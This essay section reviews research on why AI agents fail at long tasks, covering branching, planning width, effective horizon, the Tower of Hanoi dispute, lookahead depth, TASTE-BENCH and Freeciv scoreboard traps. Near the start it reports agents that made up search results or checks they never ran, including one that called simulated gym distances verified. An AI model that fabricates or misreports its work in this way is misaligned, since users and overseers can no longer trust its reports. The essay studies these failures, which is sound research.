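Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for where each failure began in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection in which people had already marked the decisive mistake in each run. Most tasks were questions that required the agents to search for information. A separate copy of Claude read each run in full and recorded the earliest fault whose effects reached the final failure. The study does not report how often a human annotator would agree with Claude.

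In 40 of the 95 runs, the fault was a wrong decision made with adequate information. In another 25, an agent made something up, such as a search result or a check it never performed. Among the Who&When runs, the median fault came 18% of the way through.

A median of 18% is earlier than a constant hazard would predict for any reasonably good system. If a system succeeded half the time and its risk of a fatal error were constant, the median error in its failed runs would come 41% of the way through. For the median to be 18%, the system would have to fail about 97% of the time. But a team that goes wrong may repeat itself for dozens of steps, which lengthens the run and makes the original fault look earlier as a share of it. Recording the earliest fault also lowers the figure.

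In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the mistake before the final failure. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. In one case, an agent assigned to verify some gyms noted that the distances to them were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

Every run in the sample failed, so these figures don't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general. A run is more likely to succeed, and so be excluded, when the agent notices a mistake and fixes it. The 68 runs do show that more information alone would not have prevented many of the failures.

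### What counts as one decision

All of these calculations need a rule for where one decision ends and the next begins, and no standard rule exists. If the new database has 30 tables and the engineer's choice of how to arrange them counts as 30 decisions rather than one, the migration has 32 decisions instead of 3. With p still at 0.95, its predicted chance of success falls from 86% to 19%, well below the negotiation's 54%.

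Ord's model avoids this problem because smaller pieces each carry less risk. If an engineer gets each of thirty table choices right 99.8% of the time, together they carry the same risk as one choice the engineer gets right 95% of the time. A count of decisions is therefore useful only with a value of p measured on decisions of the same size.

One solution is to let the test's designer define what counts as a decision. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a description of the situation plus a question with listed answers, such as which button to press next. This makes decisions easy to count and score, but the count includes trivial choices, and somebody has to write the list of options, which open-world strategy does not provide. Scores on single decisions are also a poor guide to performance on whole tasks. Three models tied at 67.8% accuracy on single steps taken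 from recorded runs, while the best success rate on complete tasks was 32.9%, by a different model.

The most direct way to find out whether a choice mattered is a counterfactual test. A researcher restores the situation just before the choice, substitutes another option, and lets the agent continue to the end. If success rates differ clearly after many runs with each option, the choice mattered. Telling a 50% success rate from a 60% one takes about 390 runs per option, so testing just two options at each of the negotiation's twelve decisions would take more than 9,000 runs.

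The result also depends on the agent that finishes the run. A strong negotiator might recover from a poor opening price when a weak one would not, so the same choice can matter for one agent and not for the other. To get a count that depends only on the task, the researcher would need an agent that does the rest of the task perfectly.

Changing one choice at a time can also miss a mistake. Suppose the grower sows the south field and waters it by can. Switching to a hose doesn't save the crop, because the field still floods. Switching to the north field but keeping the can doesn't save it either, because that field is too dry. Each test suggests that the choice didn't matter, but changing both would have produced a crop. This may be common, since Wang, Wen and colleagues found a second, independent fault that also contributed to the failure in 26 of their 95 runs.

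Annotators can judge a run by reading it, which takes far less work and is possible even when nobody can restore the earlier situation. But they see only the path the agent took, so they have to imagine how the alternatives would have turned out. The Who&When labels are judgements of this kind, made by annotators looking for the step whose correction would have prevented the failure.

The step Claude marked as the start of the fault matched the human label in 40 of the 88 runs and was within one step of it in 52. On the longer runs, which had a median of about 33 steps, only 45% were within one step. We should expect some disagreement, because Claude was looking for the earliest fault and the human labelers were looking for the decisive one. Wang, Wen and colleagues didn't rerun any of the tasks, so nobody knows which of the marked steps would have changed the outcome.

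## Branching and depth: the size of the search

The formula p^n includes the number of decisions in a task but not the number of options at each one. Suppose an agent picks at random among b options at each decision, and only one is right. Then p is 1/b, and the agent gets d decisions in a row right about once in b^d attempts. A tree with branching factor b and depth d also has b^d paths, because each decision multiplies the number of paths by b.

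A wide, shallow tree can be about as large as a narrow, deep one. Four decisions with 35 options each give about 1.5 million paths (35^4), and nine decisions with 5 options each give about 2 million (5^9). But extra depth adds more paths than extra width. Doubling the options per decision in the first tree to 70 multiplies the number of paths by 16, to 24 million. Doubling its depth to eight decisions squares the number, to 2.25 trillion.

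The formula is exact only if every decision has the same number of options. For example, the grower's tree has six paths, but its average branching factor is 2.5, so the formula gives 2.5², or 6.25.

A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, and a typical game lasts about 80 moves, counting each player's moves separately. That makes roughly 10^123 possible games. Go has about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, which makes roughly 10^360. No computer could examine all the possible games of either, yet programs beat the best human players at both.

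### Why the raw size misleads

Chess programs win because they skip nearly all of the search tree. Suppose a program has found one move that keeps the game level. It then checks a second move and finds that the first reply it considers wins its queen. The program can drop the second move without checking the other 34 replies, since one strong reply is enough to rule the move out. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning. A program that checks the best moves first needs to examine only 2,449 of the 1.5 million paths in a search four moves deep, and it still finds a move as good as a full search would.

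A heuristic, or rule of thumb, can cut the tree much further, but it may also cut the best move. A player who seriously considers only three moves in each position has 81 paths to examine over four moves. If each shortlist of three includes the best move 98% of the time, twelve shortlists in a row will all include it only 78% of the time.

Raw size also counts the same position many times. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player tries to move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With eight disks, the shortest solution takes 255 moves, and nearly every position allows three legal moves, so there are about 10^121 sequences of that length, not far short of the number of chess games. But each disk is on one of three pegs, so the puzzle has only 3^8, or 6,561, positions, and a computer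 can check them all in an instant.

### Width: how many facts a planner must track at once

Researchers have looked for measures that predict how much computation a search takes better than b^d. One comes from classical planning, a branch of AI in which the planner knows the starting state, the goal and the exact effect of every action. A state is a list of facts that are true, such as "block A is on block B".

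*Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* (Lipovetzky and Geffner, 2012) defined a problem's width. Song, Umboh and colleagues, in *Computing Planning Width*, compare the idea to crossing a river on a chain of stepping stones. Each stone is a small set of facts, and the first is true at the start. It must be possible to extend any shortest plan for one stone into a shortest plan for the next by adding one action, and any shortest plan for the last stone must also be a shortest plan for the goal. The size of a chain is the number of facts in its largest stone, and the problem's width is the size of the smallest chain that meets these conditions.

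In an example from Song and colleagues, three blocks are stacked with A on B and B on C, and the goal is to put C on A. "The gripper is holding C" can't be the second-to-last stone by itself, because one of the shortest ways to pick up C involves putting B on A, which blocks A. The stone needs two facts, that the gripper is holding C and that nothing is on A, so the problem has a width of 2.

A problem's width limits how many states a simple search has to expand. The algorithm looks at states one action from the start, then states two actions away, and so on, discarding any state that doesn't make some set of up to k facts true for the first time in the search. *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (Bonet and Geffner, 2023) shows that with N possible facts, the algorithm expands at most N^k states, and that it finds a shortest plan if the problem's width is k or less.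 A problem with 100 facts could have 2^100 states, but the search expands at most 100 of them with k = 1 and 10,000 with k = 2. This bound grows exponentially with the width and doesn't depend on the length of the plan.

Lipovetzky and Geffner tested how common low width is. They took standard problems from 37 domains, such as delivering packages and running elevators, and split each problem with several goals into single-goal problems. Of the resulting 37,921 problems, the algorithm solved 91%, while an ordinary breadth-first search solved 23%. At least half of that gap comes from a single domain that supplied 21,859 of the problems. With each domain weighted equally, the algorithm needed a k of 1 for 37% of problems and 2 for another 51%.

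Bonet and Geffner attribute these low widths to general rules. In each domain with low width, some rule solves every problem optimally, and a planner can follow the rule's path by tracking a few facts at a time, even if it isn't given the rule.

Problems get harder when several goals must hold at once. Putting one block on another has a width of at most 2, however many blocks there are, but building a whole arrangement has no such limit. Lipovetzky and Geffner's method reaches one goal, keeps it, and searches for the next. It solved all 50 of their full Blocks World problems, but in some domains it can leave the remaining goals out of reach. A supplier who settled each term of the negotiation separately would run the same risk, since the easiest way to win on price may leave too little money for fast delivery.

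Width has two drawbacks as a measure of difficulty. Song and colleagues proved that deciding whether a problem's width is below a given number is, in general, as hard as deciding whether the problem has a solution. Width also measures difficulty only for a planner with no prior knowledge. A Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, and 60 facts describe it, one for each pairing of disk and peg. A search with k = 3 expands at most 60³, or 216,000, states, which is too few to contain a plan that long, so the puzzle's width must be at least 4. The width grows as disks are added, but anyone who knows the trick can solve the puzzle without searching.

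### The effective horizon: how far ahead an agent must look

Classical planners are given the effects of every action, but a reinforcement learning agent has to learn them by trying. If it has A actions at each of T steps, there are A^T possible sequences. When only one earns a reward, the agent may have to try nearly all of them. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) set out to explain why learning algorithms often succeed much sooner.

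They built their explanation on a simple algorithm. At each step, it tries every possible sequence of the next k actions and finishes each attempt with random actions, repeating this m times per sequence. It then commits to the first action of the sequence with the best average reward and moves on to the next step. In total this takes T² × A^k × m actions, which equals T² × A^H if

H = k + log_A(m)

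The effective horizon is the smallest H at which the algorithm has at least an even chance of finding the best plan. It is roughly how many steps ahead an agent must search exhaustively before random play is enough to evaluate the remaining steps.

Suppose a game offers three actions at each of its 50 steps, and that looking one step ahead is enough if the agent plays randomly to the end 81 times after each action and averages the results. Since 81 is 3^4, the effective horizon is 1 + 4 = 5. This method then needs about 600,000 actions (50² × 3^5), whereas trying sequences one by one could take more than 10^25. The opening of the Atari game Freeway has the same number of actions and steps, and Laidlaw and colleagues calculated that its effective horizon is at most 10.2. The widely used learning algorithms PPO and DQN each solved it in under 1.5 million actions.

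The effective horizon depends on how much the agent can learn from the rewards. If only one sequence of actions earns a reward, the horizon is about as long as the game. If every correct action earns a point, the horizon is very short, even when the agent receives all the points at the end. This is because an attempt that begins with a correct action still scores higher on average, even if every later action is random.

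Laidlaw and colleagues tested the effective horizon on 155 game environments from Atari, Procgen and MiniGrid. In 104 of them, the agent could play perfectly by always choosing the action with the best average result when the rest of the game was played at random. They then used the measure to estimate how many actions PPO and DQN would need to solve each game. Across the games each algorithm solved, the rank correlation between estimate and result was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN. Estimates based on A^T had correlations of only 0.24 and 0.15. The effective horizon did about as well as using one algorithm's results to predict the other's, which gave a correlation of 0.77.

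It was also better at predicting whether PPO would solve a game at all within five million actions. It was right in 86% of cases, compared with 63% for A^T. (PPO solved 61% of the games, so always predicting success would have done nearly as well as A^T.)

Those games had no element of chance. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, added a 25% chance at each step that the game would repeat the previous action. They also designed a new algorithm that works only when a short lookahead is enough. It solved 85% of the games that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of the games that both failed to solve.

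Calculating the effective horizon exactly requires a complete table of a game's states, and some of the tables in the 2023 work had more than 100 million states. Nobody could draw up such a table for a negotiation. Researchers would also learn little from random play in a negotiation. A supplier that made a sensible first offer and then eleven random ones would almost never end up with a profitable contract, so it would need an enormous number of trials to learn whether the first offer was good.

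### The puzzle dispute of 2025

In June 2025, a public argument broke out over whether AI models fail at long plans or at plans that need a lot of search. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, on four kinds of puzzle at increasing sizes. The models could not run code, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size in every puzzle. Most of the argument concerned two of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing.

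The Tower of Hanoi has long solutions but requires almost no search. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the n − 1 back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2^n − 1 moves for n disks. The player can do this without planning by moving the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed direction on every other turn and, on the turns between, making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk.

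In River Crossing, several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Three pairs with a boat for two need only 11 crossings, but there is no equally simple rule for choosing the next one. The first crossing has 21 possible boatloads, of which 9 are safe. The player has to check both banks and the boat for every crossing.

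Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. With ten disks, it often made about 100 correct moves before its first mistake. Yet it failed the 11-move River Crossing puzzle, usually after about four moves. Solution length alone can't explain this pattern, and the obvious alternative explanation is that River Crossing requires more search.

Shojaee and colleagues rejected that explanation because the search space for the 11-move crossing is far smaller than that for the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, where models also began to fail. The number of positions supports this, since six people and a boat, each on one of two banks, can be arranged in at most 128 ways, compared with 6,561 for the eight disks. The researchers suspected that the models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training. Both explanations may be partly right, because a model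 that has learned the rule for the Tower of Hanoi doesn't have to search, while a model with no rule for River Crossing has to search even a small space.

#### Lawsen's reply

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the test design. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, so Apple had marked models as failing at impossible puzzles. Lawsen also argued that models cut their Tower of Hanoi answers short because the lists of moves were too long. When asked for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models did very well. Finally, Lawsen objected to using the minimum number of moves as a measure of difficulty. (Apple called this number compositional depth, a term HORIZON uses for the number of subtasks joined together.)

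The objection about impossible puzzles was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases from a revised version. But the objection doesn't explain why models failed on the puzzle with three pairs, which is solvable.

The argument about length is weaker. Lawsen corrected an early calculation that greatly overstated how much text the answers required. At the corrected rate of 10 tokens per move, the eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 of the 64,000 available tokens. Lawsen then suggested that models chose to stop early. But stopping early would have left a correct, unfinished list, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40 of 255.

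Lawsen's program test used too few trials for firm conclusions, as the paper says. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model could write it from memory. Lawsen's table gives the Tower of Hanoi a branching factor of 1, which is right only for a player who already knows which move to make. Most positions allow three moves.

#### What later tests found

Two later papers tested whether the length of the answers caused the failures. One of them, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), covers only the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution. It reports that no answer reached the 30,000-token limit, so lack of space was not the main reason for failure.

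In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth between the same positions.

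Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' results on River Crossing separate length from search more clearly. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 crossings. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, which can be done in 11. With room for four, two pairs can repeatedly cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, so no actor is ever separated from the right agent. With room for three, the player has to split pairs up, and very few sequences work. The researchers ran each version only ten times, but the difference is the opposite of what length predicts.

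Models could therefore fail at the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing for different reasons. A model that knows the rule for the Tower of Hanoi but follows it correctly on only 99% of moves has an 8% chance of making 255 correct moves in a row. Apple's finding that models did no better when given the algorithm fits this explanation, since having the algorithm doesn't stop a model from making slips. In the five-pair River Crossing, by contrast, the hard part is finding a sequence that works.

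More recent work on puzzles considers other factors besides length. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that three properties determine how well a model can learn a puzzle: how local the effects of each move are, how many actions are available, and how fast solutions lengthen as the puzzle grows. All the models in the original dispute are now old, so their scores are only of historical interest.

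### How far ahead models and people look

Researchers can estimate a model's lookahead depth from its written reasoning. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for four-in-a-row, a game on a board of four rows and nine columns. Players take turns to fill any empty square, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is less common online than chess, so models are less likely to have memorised good moves.

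Chen and colleagues held a tournament of 27 models, but could read the full reasoning of only 14, counting one model twice because it ran at two effort settings. The other 13, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, provide only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis left them out. Its findings therefore don't cover the strongest closed models of 2025 or late 2026.

GPT-5 then turned 9,696 reasoning traces into trees of the moves each model had considered. On a sample of 140 traces, its figure for the depth of the deepest move matched a human reader's 98.6% of the time. A ply is one move by one player. On average, models looked 1.78 plies ahead, which is less than their own move and the opponent's reply. Averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48.

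People look further ahead than AI models in the same game. Chen and colleagues cite *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden and colleagues, 2023), which reported that people search 4 to 6 plies deep and that stronger players search deeper. However, van Opheusden and colleagues inferred this depth by fitting a search model to people's moves, whereas the figure for AI models counts only the lookahead they wrote down and would miss any they did without writing.

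#### Breadth, depth and winning

Chen and colleagues used a regression to separate breadth, the number of first moves a model considered, from depth. Models with greater breadth won more often (p = 0.0025), but depth did not predict the win rate after breadth was taken into account (p = 0.82).

This is weak evidence that depth doesn't help. The regression had only 14 data points, and models that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.16 to +0.13 for the depth coefficient, while the estimate for breadth is 0.075, so the regression could easily have missed a substantial benefit from depth.

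The evidence that models did not use their own deeper analysis when choosing moves is stronger. Chen and colleagues compared two ways of predicting a model's move from its search tree. The first evaluated the positions at the ends of the tree and worked backward, assuming that each player would choose the best move available. The second evaluated only the position right after each candidate move. The second method predicted moves better for every model they could fit. It alone was right in 1,236 turns, compared with 512 for the first method. In contrast, van Opheusden and colleagues had found that deeper search fitted people's moves better.

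Chen and colleagues also edited the reasoning of three models and had them choose again. Deleting all the analysis of the chosen move changed the choice in 32 to 60% of turns, depending on the model. When they restored only the paragraphs about the move itself and its immediate effects, the choice changed in 2.5 to 4.5% of turns. Restoring the deeper analysis as well lowered that rate by at most 2.1 percentage points.

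The restored paragraphs may have included conclusions drawn from the deeper analysis. If a model works through six moves and then writes that the first one is strong, deleting the six moves leaves that conclusion in place. But this can't easily explain why the shortsighted predictions fitted better, because they used only the position on the board and not the model's conclusions.

Chen and colleagues point out that ignoring distant positions may even be sensible for a model that predicts them badly. Breadth is also useful in this game, because a model that never considers the one square that blocks its opponent's line will lose on the next turn, however far ahead it looks along other paths. It is not yet known whether the same pattern holds in other games or in newer models.

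### When nobody lists the options

A four-in-a-row player's options are always the empty squares. Open-world tasks have no such complete list of options, so they have no fixed branching factor. In the negotiation, the supplier's first decision has 20 options if it chooses among 20 round prices, but may have 20,000 if it can set the price to the nearest dollar. Making this change for all twelve offers would raise the number of paths from about 10^15 to about 10^51 without making the negotiation any harder.

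Many of the best options wouldn't appear on either list. The supplier might redesign the product to use less material, or hire a local firm to handle delivery. Width and the effective horizon can't account for such options because both start from a fixed set of actions. An agent in an open-world task has to think of an option before it can evaluate it, and searching further ahead from the options it already has won't reveal the ones it missed.

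The probability p equals q × r, where q is the chance that the agent thinks of the right option and r is the chance that it picks that option once it has thought of it. If q is 90% and r is 99%, the agent succeeds over the negotiation's twelve decisions 25% of the time. Raising r to 100% would increase this only to 28%, while raising q to 99%, with r still at 99%, would increase it to 79%.

Chen and colleagues found a sign of this even in a game where every option is visible. Knowing which moves were on the shortlist greatly improved predictions of the final choice for models that considered only a few moves, but added little for models that considered many.

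## Choices whose consequences appear late

An agent that has thought of the right option still has to pick it, which is harder when the options look equally good until late in the work. In the migration, the engineer might choose a table layout in ten minutes and learn only after 30 hours of copying and checking that the company's reports run too slowly on it.

Neither duration nor plan depth measures how long a mistake takes to show. Someone who assembles a large machine may work for weeks and make hundreds of dependent choices, but if a wrong part never fits, every mistake shows within a minute. The grower chooses a field in a single morning and sees the evidence four months later. The length of the delay also depends on whether it is counted in time or in further commitments. The supplier learns whether its opening price was a mistake in under 90 minutes, much sooner than the engineer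 learns about the layout, but it has to make eleven more binding offers first.

### Why late evidence makes learning harder

Trial and error works only if an error shows up in time to try something else. Suppose an engineer has 40 hours and four possible layouts, one of which works. If a ten-minute test can expose a bad layout, the engineer can rule out all three bad ones in half an hour. But if a bad layout takes 30 hours to fail, the engineer has only 10 hours left after the first failure, which isn't enough to test another.

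When evidence arrives late, it is also hard to tell which choice caused the result. A supplier choosing among three offers in each of twelve rounds would need at most 36 tries to find the right ones if it learned after each offer whether that offer was right. If it learned only at the end whether all twelve were right, it could need 3^12, or 531,441, negotiations.

Most outcomes are less strict than that, so a learner can try each choice many times and compare the average results. But every later decision adds noise. Suppose a good opening choice adds one point to the final score, and each later decision moves the score at random with a standard deviation of one point. To have an 80% chance of detecting the good choice, the learner needs about 63 runs per option if four decisions follow it, and about 1,570 longer, more expensive runs per option if a hundred follow.

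Reinforcement learning has this problem whenever it rewards only the final result. When results take a long time to arrive, that also limits how many attempts a company can give a model.

### TASTE-BENCH: picking a direction before the evidence arrives

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, tested whether models can choose well without waiting for evidence, an ability they call taste. Their benchmark, TASTE-BENCH, consists of decision forks, which are points in an agent's recorded work where it could have gone in two directions and later results show which was better. A model reads the task, the work up to the fork, and a short, neutral description of each direction, then chooses without running anything.

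The forks come from 2,677 attempts by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at software tasks, and from 1,132 attempts by older models at AI research tasks, which METR had published. Pan and colleagues found forks in two ways. For a *parallel* fork, they paired a successful attempt with a failed attempt at the same task and found where they diverged. In one pair, the agents had to repair a language model whose table of numbers for representing words was corrupted. One agent retrained the table and left the rest of the model alone, which cut the error score from about 10.5 to 7.4. The other multiplied the whole table by different factors and never got the score below 10.1.

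A *detour* fork comes from a single attempt in which the agent took one direction, hit an observable failure, and then succeeded with another. One agent was looking for the formula behind a table of data and knew that the formula contained 1/X4 plus a term that depended on X3. It tried linear functions of X3, which failed, then went through the other permitted functions and found that the term was the cosine of X3.

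GPT-5.6 Sol proposed 4,657 candidate forks, then rejected all but 1,809, for example because a crash caused the failure or because nobody could have named the better direction in advance. Four other models then tried to pick the better direction from the two descriptions alone. Pan and colleagues dropped a question as trivial if all four succeeded, which left 729 questions. The four models then read the full record, including the outcome, and the benchmark consists of the 502 questions on which they all agreed with the label.

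Models often favour whichever option comes first, so each question appears twice, with the order reversed the second time. A model gets credit only if it is right both times. Random guessing therefore scores 25% (½ × ½), and a model that always picks the first option scores zero.

The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%, and GPT-5.5 scored 59.5%. Scores were much lower when the evidence came later:

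| What would settle the choice | Questions | Average of 14 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact already visible at the fork | 158 | 62.3% | 79.7% |
| Several hints visible at the fork | 219 | 42.9% | 57.5% |
| The next observation | 56 | 31.5% | 50.0% |
| More work | 69 | 21.0% | 36.2% |

The average fell by 41 points between the first row and the last, and the changing mix of questions accounts for only about 4 of those points. Parallel forks in software were the easiest kind of question and mostly had early evidence, so the average would have fallen slightly even if a longer delay did not make any kind harder.

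The delay labels are a bigger concern. GPT-5.5 assigned them after seeing the correct answer, so it may have put some forks in the first row because their answers seemed obvious. Some of the drop would then be circular, since questions that look easy to one model are usually easier for others too.

The delays are also short. Of the 69 questions in the last row, 56 needed only a quick check, such as running one test. An agent could normally run that check before deciding, but TASTE-BENCH doesn't allow it. The other 13 questions needed substantial further work, but they are too few to show how models handle choices that take weeks to judge.

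#### Longer reasoning and other benchmarks

More reasoning didn't help overall. Pan and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna at three reasoning settings each. Between the lowest and highest settings, Sol's accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points and Luna's rose by 2.2, both within the margin of error. The one exception was Luna's accuracy on research questions, which rose from 43.8% to 54.5%. Both models reasoned longest about the forks that needed more work, where they did worst.

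TASTE-BENCH scores are only loosely related to scores on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of whether agents can fix real software bugs. Across 11 models the correlation was 0.63, so one score accounts for about 39% of the variation in the other. With so few models, the true correlation could be from 0.04 to 0.89. On the software questions alone, the measured correlation was 0.37, and the true one could be zero.

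The 14 models Pan and colleagues tested do not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra or any Google model. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, so 59.7% may already understate what the best models can do.

#### Training on hindsight

The same forks can serve as training data. Pan and colleagues told one copy of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, which direction had worked and asked it to write out its reasoning. They then trained another copy to produce that reasoning without the hint. The second copy's accuracy on software tasks it had not trained on rose from 30.0% to 47.9%, slightly above Claude Opus 5's. The improvement may have come mostly from forks where evidence appeared early. Only 36 of the 390 software questions needed more work, and Pan and colleagues don't break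 down the results by delay.

They also turned the trained model's choices into written advice for an agent attempting 41 software tasks. The agent succeeded 14.6% of the time without advice, 33.7% with the model's advice, and 39.0% when all the advice was correct. Better choices probably explain some of this gain, but the advice also included descriptions of pitfalls from earlier attempts at the same tasks and an instruction to run tests before submitting. A comparison with randomly chosen advice would have separated these effects.

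*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) supports the idea that hindsight is useful for training. Models that saw a whole run could recognise useful actions they overlooked when acting themselves. Training on those judgements improved agents on two sets of tasks, including tasks the judging model rarely completed.

### Scoreboard traps

Sometimes evidence arrives early but points the wrong way. In a strategy game, a player who spends everything on settlers may have a low score for fifty turns and then overtake everyone. Liu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, call a pair of positions a scoreboard trap if the one with the higher current score leads to the worse result. They measured how often this happens in eight games:

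| Game | Current score | Pairs that are traps |
|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | Lead in the race | 8% |
| Catan | Public victory points | 14% |
| Chess | Value of pieces | 16% |
| Hearts | Penalty points | 18% |
| Freeciv | In-game score | 26% |
| 2048 | Running score | 31% |
| Go (small board) | Area held | 39% |
| Othello | Lead in discs | 68% |

Most of the work concerns Freeciv, an open-source game in which players build cities, research technologies, and negotiate or fight with one another. Traps were most common early in the game, making up 55% of pairs in the first tenth and 8% in the last tenth, when the current score is nearly the final score.

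#### Save, branch and replay

To compare two positions, Liu and colleagues save each one and start eight copies with different random seeds. Freeciv's built-in computer players finish all eight games, and the average final score becomes the position's value. The comparison counts only if the two averages differ by more than twice their combined standard error, so a lucky battle is unlikely to decide it. Researchers can rarely repeat an agent's real work from the same point like this.

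These pairs came from different games, so a trap could simply mean that one player had a better map. Liu and colleagues also compared training games that began from the same save, at the same turn. Traps still made up 18 to 23% of pairs up to turn 69, and 7 to 10% after that.

As in any counterfactual test, the result still depends on who finishes the run, which here means Freeciv's built-in players.

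#### What the models got wrong

Liu and colleagues then gave language models written descriptions of two Freeciv positions and asked them to predict which would end better. On trap pairs, five frontier models were right 26 to 34% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Warning the best model, GPT-6 Astra, that visible scores can mislead raised its accuracy only from 34% to 38%.

A trap is by definition a pair on which the score misleads, so always picking the higher score gets every trap wrong. A model can therefore do worse than a coin toss on traps and still do better than one across all pairs. On other pairs, the frontier models were right 79 to 82% of the time. If 26% of all pairs are traps, GPT-6 Astra would be right about 69% of the time overall, compared with 74% for always picking the higher score. The model's extra knowledge of the game therefore gave it no overall advantage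 over that simple rule.

Liu and colleagues got better results from a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, by training it on 10,800 pairs from replays, labelled with their eventual outcomes. Its accuracy on traps from new games rose from 26% to 77.5%. It was also right on 88% of other pairs, so it hadn't just learned to pick whichever option was behind. At the same trap rate, it would be right about 85% of the time overall.

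Training on replay outcomes was essential. In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues trained two copies of the model on the same 3,592 pairs, one labeled with replay results and the other with GPT-5.6 Sol's opinions. The first scored 61% on traps and the second 39%, because it had learned to make the same mistakes as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of this skill was specific to the original Freeciv rules. Under a different set, the main trained model's accuracy on traps fell to 59%. GPT-6 Astra scored 49%, a difference within the margin of error.

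#### Late rewards in training

Freeciv also provides a direct test of how delay weakens training. Liu and colleagues trained an agent in phases, first on the last 20 turns of the game and then on the last 40, 80 and 120. When the only reward was the final score, the agent gained 7.1 points in the 40-turn phase, 5.0 in the 80-turn phase and 2.9 in the 120-turn phase.

The decline fits the argument about noise, but it could have other explanations. Each phase began with the agent from the previous phase, so the agent had less left to learn each time. Results also varied between the three 120-turn runs, with one getting slightly worse and the other two gaining more than 4 points. The agent gained only 0.5 points in the 20-turn phase, perhaps because a player can change little so late in the game.

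Rewarding the agent throughout the game for reaching positions the trained judge rated highly raised the 80-turn gain to 8.9 points. Over the full 120 turns, this reward did no better than the final score when used alone.

### Could anyone have known?

Low accuracy on choices whose consequences appear late can mean that the model judged badly or that nobody could have judged well. Suppose one direction succeeds 60% of the time and the other 40%. A researcher tries each once, keeps the pair only if exactly one succeeds, and labels that one correct. The better direction gets the label in about 69% of the kept pairs (0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16)), so a judge who always picked the better direction would score only 69%. The score would be even lower if the two success rates were closer.

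Luck could affect TASTE-BENCH's results because each parallel fork compares only one run in each direction. The four checking models confirmed which run did better, but nobody repeated the runs to see whether the same direction would do better again. Liu and colleagues remove much of this luck by replaying each position eight times.

But luck alone can't easily explain scores as low as 21%. The 25% figure for guessing assumes that the model guesses independently each time. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer in both orders on 448 of the 502 questions, and a model that guessed with that consistency would score about 45%. Sol scored 21.7% on the forks that needed more work. If it was about as consistent there as elsewhere, it chose the worse direction both times on roughly two thirds of them.

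The way Pan and colleagues selected the questions probably explains much of this. Of the 69 forks that needed more work, 45 were detours, which exist only because an agent had already made the wrong choice. The filter for trivial questions then removed many forks where the better direction was easy to spot. On the parallel software forks, the four models used for filtering picked the right direction from the descriptions alone 76 to 86% of the time before the filter and 35 to 64% afterwards. TASTE-BENCH therefore measures how models do on tempting mistakes, and they would probably do better on a random sample of the choices agents face.

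People also look worse relative to models when the comparison covers only moments where the people made mistakes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes 129 moments at which one of the company's researchers took a detour while working with Claude. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the researcher's next step with one suggested by a model that could not see the ending. It rated the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5 as better 51% of the time and the one from the newer Claude Mythos Preview as better 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was strong, it rated the models' suggestions as better only about 20% of the time.

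#### Human baselines

The obvious check is to give people the same forks. Pan and colleagues nearly did this. Two reviewers each chose a direction for 100 questions before seeing the outcome, then judged the choice again after seeing it. But the paper reports only the second judgements, which agreed with the labels 98.8% of the time when the reviewers had a clear preference. The first answers would have shown how predictable the forks were. Liu and colleagues did not test human players.

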